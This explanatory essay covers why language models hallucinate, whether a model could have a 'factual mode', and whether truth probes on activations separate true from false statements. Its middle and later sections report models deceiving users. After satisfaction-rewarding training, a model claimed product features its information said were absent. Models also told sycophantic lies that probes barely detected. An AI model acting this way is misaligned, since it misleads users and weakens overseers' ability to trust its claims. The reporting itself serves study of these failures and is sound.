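# Whether a language model can have a factual mode, and how training tries to produce one

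## How a language model produces true and false statements

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. People use them to write stories and to find out facts. The model uses the same procedure for both, though people often speak as if it could be switched from writing stories to stating facts. That procedure also produces false statements that look just like facts.

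### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Australia?" The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then transforms these lists through many layers of arithmetic, using billions of numbers called weights that stay the same whatever the user types. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on the text. A researcher can record activations and use them to train a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone.

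The computation ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the answer so far is "The capital of Australia is", the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.94 and "Sydney" 0.04, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are only illustrative). The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer ends. It can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is known as sampling. Over a hundred tries, the same sampling process would produce the correct answer, "Canberra", about 94 times and the wrong answer "Sydney" about four times.

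Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer, so a model that assigns probabilities to tokens also implicitly assigns one to every possible statement.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A low loss means that the model usually gave that token a high probability. The model picks up facts as a by-product. For example, text about Australia often mentions Canberra, and weights that predict such text well must somehow encode the connection. The facts that a model can produce from its weights, without documents or tools, are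 its stored knowledge. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes the resulting system as one that predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, for instance through reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards the responses that people prefer. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture at MIT, lists reducing hallucinations among the important goals of post-training.

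### Why some of the answers are false

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

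The mechanism is the same as for Canberra. Pretraining text contains many birthdays, so the model has learned that a date belongs in that position. If the text hardly ever mentions this birthday, the model spreads its probability over many dates, and sampling picks one. The resulting sentence has the grammar and tone of a true one, because the model learned grammar and tone from millions of examples and the date from few or none. The model could instead have declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", which is called abstention.

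Kalai and colleagues' analysis of false statements applies to any system fitted to the distribution of real text, whatever order it writes in. They reject the explanation that models make false statements because they write one word at a time, so that a model that has already written "Kalai was born on" has no good way to finish the sentence. They point out that people also produce one word at a time.

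### Generating and judging

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" analyzes a text generator by using it to classify statements as valid or false, in a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from the same error-free source as the training text, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from E, the set of plausible but false statements. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and as an error otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test statements classified wrongly.

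The theorem ties that share to the rate at which the model generates errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the test's construction, since each half carries only half the weight. The ratio |V|/|E| corrects for the number of valid statements relative to false ones. For birthdays it is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated or implied confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. δ measures calibration only at a single threshold, which is a much weaker check. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it rates above 1/|E| and the total probability of those same statements in real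 text.

The proof divides the judge's mistakes into two kinds. The first kind is false statements that score above the threshold. Each adds at most 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates it with probability at least 1/|E|, twice as much. The second kind is true statements that score below the threshold. These statements have some total probability in real text, and a calibrated model must assign about the same total to low-scoring statements. Very little of that total can go to the true ones, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must go to false statements.

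Suppose every item in a body of text gives somebody's birthday, with no errors and no abstentions, and a model memorises every date. Users then ask about people in the same proportions in which the text mentions them, and 20% of the questions concern people whom the training text never covered. For those people the judge misses the true date, which gives it an error rate of 10% on the test (half of 20%). Two replies per question count as valid, the true date and "I don't know", so the correction is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The table compares three ways the model could behave.

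| Behaviour | Actual error rate | 2 × misclassification | δ | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls known dates, guesses the others at random | 19.9% | 20% | 0% | 19.5% |
| Recalls known dates, answers "I don't know" to the others | 0% | 20% | 20% | none |
| Answers "I don't know" to everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | none |

So the theorem is consistent with a model that makes no errors. The second row is such a model, and a useful one. It is not calibrated in the sense of δ, because it puts 20% of its probability on abstentions that the text never contains. Horokh and Rizzo run a similar check on the model in the third row and on a perfect copy of the true distribution. The perfect copy makes no errors and has no miscalibration, but getting it would take an impractical amount of data.

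Pretraining pushes a model towards the first row. If new text states the birthday of one of the unfamiliar people, the guesser, which gave the true date a probability of 1/365, has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the last 1% over the calendar has a loss of about 10.5, so cross-entropy favours the guesser. Kalai and colleagues generalize the argument. They multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale so that everything adds up to one. The slope of the loss at a factor of one is then equal in size to δ. As long as δ is not zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, and training tends to make it. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

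*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, finds that errors remain even when the training text includes many examples of "I don't know". The calibrated learner constructed in the 2025 proof helps to explain why. It abstains on each question exactly as often as the text does, whether or not it has seen the answer.

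### Facts that appear once

In the birthday example the 20% was simply given. For a real body of text nobody can list the facts that are missing, but there is an old way of estimating their share, which goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a survey each belong to a species that the observers recorded only once, then roughly a fifth of the next birds will belong to species that they have not recorded at all. Kalai and Santosh Vempala first applied this to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a setting without questions or abstentions. The later work adds both. It defines the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

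error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term allows for bad luck in sampling.

If the text contains 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear just once, then sr is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a calibrated model must get at least 18% of answers wrong. A companion result shows that some calibrated model errs on no more than about 20.1%. The lower bound is therefore nearly tight, but only for a large corpus. With one million statements and the same share of single appearances, the sampling term alone is almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues leave out these corrections when they state the result as a rule of thumb, that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained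 model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

In the proof, the ideal learner makes no errors on facts that appear only once in the training data. Its errors concern people who never appear there, and the proof uses the number of once-seen facts only to estimate how often questions about such people will come up.

### How far the bound reaches

The result rests on strong assumptions, some of which make models look more reliable than they are. It assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, although real text contains plenty and models repeat them. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. Other assumptions limit what the result covers. Each question must have a single correct answer,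 chosen at random and independently of every other answer, so that no pattern could help. There must also be many more plausible falsehoods than truths. *Innovation* (2026) works out this condition for the 2023 version of the result. It finds that a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the total probability of the statements missing from the training text, but that the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

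The singleton bound assumes that facts are random, so it applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, but not to systematic facts, such as sums. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates this distinction from Kalai and Vempala. One can learn arbitrary facts only by observation, but the truth of systematic facts follows from rules, so someone who has never seen 17 + 38 can still work it out.

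Models get systematic facts wrong too, for other reasons. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor fit between the model and the task. Other causes of error they list are problems that no computer could feasibly solve and questions unlike anything in the training data.

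Invented references to books and articles have been among the best-known hallucinations, even though the singleton rate for titles should be low. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear several times. These hallucinations do not contradict a lower bound based on the singleton rate, but they do show that counting rare facts can miss a large part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may just be a worse store of titles than a database.

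The direct experimental evidence comes from small models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple word-pair models on film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) and varied the singleton rate, the share of facts that appeared only once. As this rate rose from 0% to 100%, hallucinations rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope is half what the singleton rate alone would suggest, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

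Miao and Kearns then tested the other term by deliberately making models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small model with a different design from most chatbots, on synthetic biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to most chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%. The exact coefficients also shifted with the model and the data, and Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide. That seems the right way to use it, because the evidence supports the direction of the effect but doesn't justify estimating a current chatbot's hallucination rate from a count of rare facts.

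Kalai and colleagues, who proved the bound, argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They note that one could easily build a system that answers a fixed list of questions and abstains on the rest. OpenAI explains in its summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, that models can abstain when they are uncertain. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Post-training can give up the calibration that pretraining produced, and it has reduced hallucinations considerably. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining ones largely on tests that reward guessing. In November 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The models wrongly answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

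## What would count as a factual mode

A factual mode is a state that a model can enter and leave, in which its assertions depend on what is true or supported by its evidence, and not only on what text is likely. The model's evidence includes its stored knowledge, any documents in the prompt, and the results of tools such as a search engine. Outside this mode, the model is in free generation, which is the ordinary continuation of text with no requirement that the statements be true.

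The most important word in the definition is "depends". In a town where it rains on one day in twenty, a forecaster who announces "no rain" every morning is right 95% of the time, but her forecasts do not depend on the weather. If she instead announces a 5% chance of rain every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but her listeners still learn nothing about any particular day.

### What fewer errors can mean

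Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 200 wrong. The developer then changes something, and the number of wrong answers falls to 120. At least three different changes would produce that result.

| Change | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| The model learns 80 of the missing facts | 880 | 120 | 0 |
| It abstains on 40% of the questions, picked at random | 480 | 120 | 400 |
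| It abstains on 80 questions that it would have got wrong | 800 | 120 | 80 |

A model that learns more facts may still guess as freely as before about everything else. Random abstention avoids 80 wrong answers but also loses 320 correct ones. The selective case is the only one in which the decision to answer depends on what the model knows, and even there the change could be permanent, leaving the model no other state to return to.

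A factual tone is even weaker evidence of a factual mode. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays in exactly the format a correct one would have. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) predicts that training on people's preferences should make answers suit a conversation better before it makes them more constrained by the facts.

Accuracy is saying what is true, while honesty is saying what one's own information supports, even if that information is wrong. A railway clerk who reads out a departure time from last year's timetable, believing it to be current, is honest but may be inaccurate. If he makes up a time and it happens to be right, he is accurate but not honest. A factual mode is closer to honesty, since both concern the link between information and assertion. But a speaker can be honest all the time, whereas a model can also leave a mode.

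### Nozick's two conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-developed account of this kind of dependence in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), which *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988) abridges. He wanted to know what separates knowledge from a belief that happens to be true. In one of his examples, two people are in his office, and he has strong evidence that the first owns a Ford, so he concludes that someone in the office owns one. The first person no longer owns a Ford, but the second, a stranger, does. Nozick's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't know that someone in the office owns a Ford.

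Nozick's account has four conditions for a person S to know a statement p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p. In symbols: not-p → not-(S believes that p).
4. If p were true, S would believe that p. In symbols: p → S believes that p.

The arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". It covers only situations close to the actual one, so a belief does not have to survive every imaginable deception. Nozick says that a true belief tracks the truth when it meets both conditions 3 and 4. The Ford belief fails condition 3, because he would have held it even if nobody in the office had owned a Ford.

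Condition 4 excludes beliefs that S would have lost in slightly different circumstances, so it is not redundant even though p is already true and S already believes it. Nozick borrows a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and all the media then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Had he heard them, he would have stopped believing it like everyone else, so his belief does not track the truth.

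Whether someone tracks a fact also depends on the surroundings. A driver who sees a barn in ordinary countryside may well know that it is a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché copies, he doesn't know this even when he is looking at a real barn, because a copy would have fooled him. Similarly, a language model could track the facts on ordinary questions but not on questions where a popular misconception competes with the right answer, so a tester should include both kinds.

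To apply the conditions to a language model, one can replace belief with assertion and add the state that the model is in. For a model in state m, asked about p:

- not-p → not-(the model in m asserts p)
- p → the model in m asserts p

These versions don't require the model to have beliefs. Nozick's full theory also holds fixed the method a person uses to form a belief, and here the state m plays the role of that method. Arithmetic needs separate treatment because 17 + 38 is 55 in every possible situation. Since a tester can't change that fact, she can change the question to 17 + 39 and see whether the model's answer changes to 56.

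The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) points out that on Nozick's conditions a person can know "p and q" without knowing q, which many critics take to refute his account as a theory of knowledge. The objection matters less for a test of assertions, but a model can similarly track a compound claim without tracking each part of it. Anyone checking a long answer therefore has to check its claims separately.

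### Tracking the world and tracking the evidence

A model tracks the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia only in a limited sense. If the Australian parliament had chosen another site early in the twentieth century, a century of text would name that site, and so would a model trained on it. But if the government moved the capital tomorrow, the model's weights would not change, and it would keep answering "Canberra" unless it was given new information.

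In Reynolds's terms, an output has derivative answerability when corrections made by the people who wrote the text still constrain it through training. It has live answerability when a new discrepancy between the output and the facts can still reach the model and affect what it produces. Corrective control is more demanding, because the model, together with its tools and checkers, must be able to detect a new error and repair it. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, to mean a pattern of support that lets us expect success in similar cases.

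One of Reynolds's examples is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated laboratory instrument can produce it, with logs and reference standards that would expose a mistake. A model working from text alone can produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same meaning and may be true in both cases, but the number depends on the actual amount of lead only when the instrument produces it.

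So there are two links to examine, one from the world to the evidence and one from the evidence to the assertion. The newspaper readers who believed the denial of the dictator's death followed their evidence faithfully, and it led them away from the truth. A model that summarises a forged document correctly is in the same position. Writing E(p) for "the model's evidence supports p", the conditions for tracking evidence are:

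- not-E(p) → not-(the model in m asserts p)
- E(p) → the model in m asserts p

A factual mode can only make a model's assertions depend on its evidence. The accuracy of that evidence depends on the training text, the documents and the tools, and the model's state has little effect on those unless the model can decide to look something up. The definition therefore allows an assertion to depend on what is true or on what the evidence supports, because no state of a model, or of a person, could guarantee the truth in every case.

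### Five tests

The five tests below combine these ideas and are not an established standard. A model would not pass any of them just by making fewer errors.

1. Switching: someone can turn the mode on and off while the model's stored knowledge stays the same. A tester puts the same questions to the same weights in both states, then checks that turning the mode off brings back the old behaviour. If errors fell because the developer trained the model on more facts, there is nothing to turn off.

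2. Internal cause: the model's activations differ in an identifiable way between the two states, and altering that difference changes the answers. A probe that can tell the states apart isn't enough, because it may be detecting the wording of the prompt. Fewer errors are compatible with almost any internal arrangement, so they reveal very little here.

3. Sensitivity: the answers change when the facts or the evidence change, and stay the same when only irrelevant wording does. A tester might alter a date in a supplied document, or remove the document. A model can score well on a fixed list of questions with memorised answers that would not change in either case.

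4. Transfer: the mode works on subjects that the training behind it did not cover. If training on medical questions reduces errors in medicine but not in law, the likeliest explanation is that the model learned some medicine.

5. Abstention: the model declines to answer when its evidence supports no answer, and answers when it does. Fewer errors could come from random or blanket abstention, so a tester also has to count the correct answers lost.

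The transfer test is compatible with Reynolds's view that improvements will be selective. He predicts that retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to use, should help most where a task needs access to records, and that comparing several of the model's own answers should help most where the problem is inconsistency. If a single method helped equally everywhere, he would count that against his account. The transfer test requires a model to depend on evidence in the same way on every subject, not to know about every subject. Where the model has no evidence, it should abstain more often rather than give more correct answers.

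A model can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree, and it can pass some tests but not others. A model that was sensitive to evidence on every subject, and always abstained when it lacked the information to answer, would fail the switching test. It would therefore have no factual mode, though it would be better than a model with one for anyone who only wanted facts.

### The argument from a single process

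Some people think that no test could find a factual mode, because a model writes everything in the same way. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, expressed this idea about large language models (LLMs) in December 2023, when he said that "hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He called the models dream machines. In his account, a prompt starts a dream that usually goes somewhere useful, and people call it hallucination only when the result is false.

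Written out as an argument against a factual mode, the idea has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A language model produces every statement, true or false, by the same procedure. It computes probabilities for the next token, picks one and repeats.
2. Training fitted those probabilities to text, and no step in the procedure compares a statement with the world.
3. Therefore truth makes no difference to what the model outputs. Its true statements are likely text that happens to be true.
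4. In a factual mode, truth or evidence would make a difference.
5. Therefore a language model cannot have a factual mode. A prompt or further training can only change which text is likely.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater give a philosophical version in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares about the truth and wants to hide it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who praises the people of a town for making it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they did. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that bullshit need not be false. The bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing, since he seems to be informing people and isn't.

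Hicks, Humphries and Slater define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, while soft bullshit does not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions it cannot intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which was to produce convincing human-like text. They accept that a model can say true things more often than chance, because true statements are often likely ones, but they think a human bullshitter can too. They also don't think that giving the model a database solves the problem, because it writes its database queries in the same way as everything else.

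### Replies

The argument is weak where it moves from the first two premises to the conclusion that truth makes no difference. A printer puts ink on paper the same way for a novel as for thermometer readings, but the readings still depend on the temperature because of what happens before the printing. In a language model, picking a token is like printing, and the computation that sets the probabilities beforehand can differ from one prompt to another. For a sum, it might carry out the addition, and for an unfamiliar birthday, it might spread the probability over the dates of the year. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both write one token at a time, yet only R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly.

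Evidence about the world can affect the probabilities through the training text or the prompt, even though no step compares a statement with the world. The objection about databases has the same answer. A model may well write a bad query, but when it writes a good one and uses the result, a different entry in the database would have led to a different answer, which is the dependence a factual mode requires.

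*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that a model's indifference to the truth can vary while its way of writing stays the same. In a simulated shop, a model advised a customer who wanted a particular feature at a low price. The experimenters controlled whether the model's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded user satisfaction.

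| What the model's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the model was about 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when it was present than when it was absent. Afterwards, the difference was about 30 points. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The model produced text one token at a time both before and after the training, so producing text this way does not by itself determine how far claims depend on information.

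Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it had worked out. They defined a Bullshit Index for this:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(q(1 − q))

The model's "belief" is the probability it gives to a statement in a separate multiple-choice question. μ₁ is the average belief for statements it claims are true, μ₀ the average for those it claims are false, σ the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose it gives half the statements a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and claims that exactly the first half are true. Then r is (0.8/0.4) × 0.5 = 1, and the index is 0. If its claims are unrelated to its beliefs, μ₁ equals μ₀ and the index is 1. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also has an index of 0, because r is −1. Liang and colleagues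 treat that as lying, so a low index alone doesn't show that a model is honest.

They conclude that the model mostly kept track of the truth but became less committed to reporting it. A critic could reply that a multiple-choice answer is another output of the same model, not a view of its beliefs. That objection seems fair, but it doesn't affect the table, which compares the model's claims with information that the experimenters controlled. Two other limits matter more to whether a model can have a factual mode. The experiment compared two sets of weights, not one model in two states, so it didn't test whether a model can switch between states. The training also weakened the model's dependence on the evidence, so it would take other experiments to show how far training can strengthen it.

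*The Polite Liar* (2025) blames reinforcement learning from human feedback for models' indifference to truth. It argues that the training rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth, so a model learns to seem reliable. This claim is too strong, since raters can notice mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which this kind of training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The claim is also incompatible with the single-process argument, because if the indifference comes from the reward, a different reward could reduce it.

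Fisher objects that a model with no mental states might be no more capable of indifference than the wind, which makes a "shhh" sound in the trees without being a bullshitter. She therefore defines mindless bullshitting by a procedure instead of an attitude. It is giving content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the content is true. She thinks models do this by default but don't have to. A system could check a draft against other sources before showing it to the user, or pass a question to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that calculates answers from stored data.

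Fisher's own example shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a model checks its claims. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story about a garden party in 1992. In November it replied to the same prompt that it knew of no such incident. Fisher notes that other users could still get false stories from similar prompts, so the new reply may not have come from a check.

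Her standard also requires less than a factual mode does. A model can meet it while checking poor sources and giving false answers. She imagines a model that assesses its statements and releases only those it judges to be false. This model would not be bullshitting on her definition, but it would fail both tracking conditions. A factual mode requires the assessment to make true assertions more likely.

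In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Andrew Routledge (2025) thinks that Fisher and other critics only partly answered Hicks, Humphries and Slater. He argues that the bullshit thesis has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, drawing on philosophical theories of what gives an artefact its function. These theories matter because the thesis relies heavily on what chatbots were designed to do. Engineers can build a model to continue text and later adapt it to answer questions, so its original purpose cannot determine what the adapted model does.

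According to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy distinguished the language model from the assistant built on it, and accepted that assistants have a hallucination problem. He listed several ways to reduce it, including retrieval, tools, checking and reading uncertainty from activations. The last method could work only if the model sometimes computes wrong answers differently from right ones.

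The single-process argument does show that picking likely tokens does not guarantee truth, and that a true answer does not prove the model tracked the facts. Experiments would have to settle whether the computation before a token is picked ever depends on evidence in the right way.

### Hard cases

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a table, does sums with a calculator, and abstains on everything else. It easily passes the abstention test, and its answers to sums change correctly with the numbers, though its other answers change only when somebody edits the table. The system has no factual mode because it has only one state.

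An engineer could connect this system to a model that writes stories and add a switch between them. The combination would have something like a factual mode, but the story-writing model would be unchanged. Reynolds attributes such properties to an "arrangement", his term for a model together with the records, tools and checkers available for a task. He includes only things that can affect the output, because otherwise every chatbot would be credited with all of human science. Under the definition used here, a mode belongs to the model only if the model's own state changes.

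A model that always replies "I don't know" never asserts a falsehood, so it meets the condition on false statements. It fails the condition on true ones, because it would not assert p even if p were true and supported by its evidence. Both of Nozick's conditions are necessary, because a test that only penalized errors would rank this model above any useful model that sometimes makes mistakes.

Outdated facts are harder to judge. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2024, a town elects a new mayor in 2025, and the model names the old one when asked who the mayor is. The answer is false, but it follows from the model's evidence. If the model would name the new mayor after reading a current news report, it may well be in a factual mode with old information. If the prompt gives today's date as 2026, however, the model has evidence that its information is two years old and that mayors change.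 Its evidence then no longer supports a flat statement about who is mayor now, so a model in a factual mode should answer with something like "the mayor in 2024 was ...".

Finally, suppose a novelist asks for a story, and the model invents a character, writing that a pharmacist called Ellen Marsh works at 14 Harbour Street. By chance, a real pharmacist of that name works there. The sentence is true, but the model would have written it even if she had never existed, so it fails the condition on false statements. Fisher would add that the sentence was never a factual claim, because the novelist did not ask for facts.

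Fiction can also draw on real knowledge. The same story might correctly place the Australian parliament in Canberra because the model learned this in training. The model is still in free generation, because it can put the parliament in Sydney if the novelist asks. In a factual mode, it should not state as fact that the parliament sits in Sydney, however likely the surrounding text makes that sentence.

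## Internal signals that separate true from false statements

When a model writes a story that puts the Australian parliament in Sydney, its activations can still contain information that this is false. A researcher could read that information with a truth probe, a probe trained on statements already known to be true or false.

### Training and reading a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran each statement through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and recorded the activations at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. Each of the model's 32 layers yields a list h of 4,096 numbers. The probe turns one such list into a probability:

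p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w is a list of 4,096 weights. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w until the formula gives high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements. To apply the probe to a new statement, the researcher subtracts μ from h, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. These are the probe's estimates, not the language model's confidence. Researchers call w a truth direction because it is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones.

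The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but ranks false statements above true ones.

Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), separated true from false statements without giving the classifier any labels. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), presented evidence that a single linear direction was enough to separate them, and that the same direction worked on new topics and sentence structures. These results suggested that models might have one general representation of truth, though later tests make that look too simple.

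### How far probes transfer

A high score on new statements of the same kind is weak evidence of a truth signal, because a probe with 4,096 numbers as input may well detect something other than truth that happens to divide one set of similar sentences. Testing the same w on different kinds of statements is more informative.

Negation is a good test of these probes because adding "not" reverses a sentence's truth without changing its other words. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements. One interpretation is that the early layers encode whether a city and a country belong together, and the model processes "not" only later. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements classified both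 kinds well.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's transfer results with those of a classifier that used only the wording of each statement, not the language model's activations. After training on "larger than" statements about numbers, this classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, as expected if it had learned which numbers tend to come first in true sentences. Marks and Tegmark's own probe got 7% right on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, barely better than the wording classifier, and 55% on the 70-billion-weight version, which is much better but still close to chance. The gap between the two models fits the hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that transfer depends more on the language model than on the probe.

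Probes also transfer less well when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these five-city lists scored 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57. The activations separated true from false five-city statements to some extent, but along a different direction from the one that worked for two cities. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues accept that length may explain part of the difference.

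Changing the dataset can have a similar effect. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Fitting on more than one dataset raised the scores by more than 20 percentage points in several post-trained models, but hardly helped GPT-2. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but that most pairs of tasks had nearly perpendicular truth directions. However, it counted any cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly perpendicular. This is a generous threshold, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in thousands of dimensions would normally be much closer to 90 degrees apart.

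Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also doubt that the ordinary angle between two probes is the right measure of their similarity. Activations vary along only a few directions, so most dimensions add noise to the comparison. When the researchers weighted each direction by how much the activations varied along it, the similarity of two probes predicted their transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine).

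Ying and colleagues' main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers collected these lies by asking the model science and mathematics questions, asking again after a supposed expert had stated a preferred answer, and keeping the cases in which the model switched to that answer. Post-training seems to have widened the gap. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the post-trained one.

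A probe trained on all the domains at once did well on every one of them, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side. The probe's success shows that one formula can cover all the domains, but the model may not have a single signal behind them. If truth about cities lies along one direction and sycophancy along another, a probe can add the two directions and do well on both. Ying and colleagues suggest this possibility, and they warn that a new kind of deception might still escape a broadly trained probe.

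### Why predicting text could teach a truth signal

Pretraining does not label statements as true or false, so it is not obvious why a model should learn to separate them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a model learns this because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A page claiming that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that can distinguish accurate pages from inaccurate ones will predict the next claim better.

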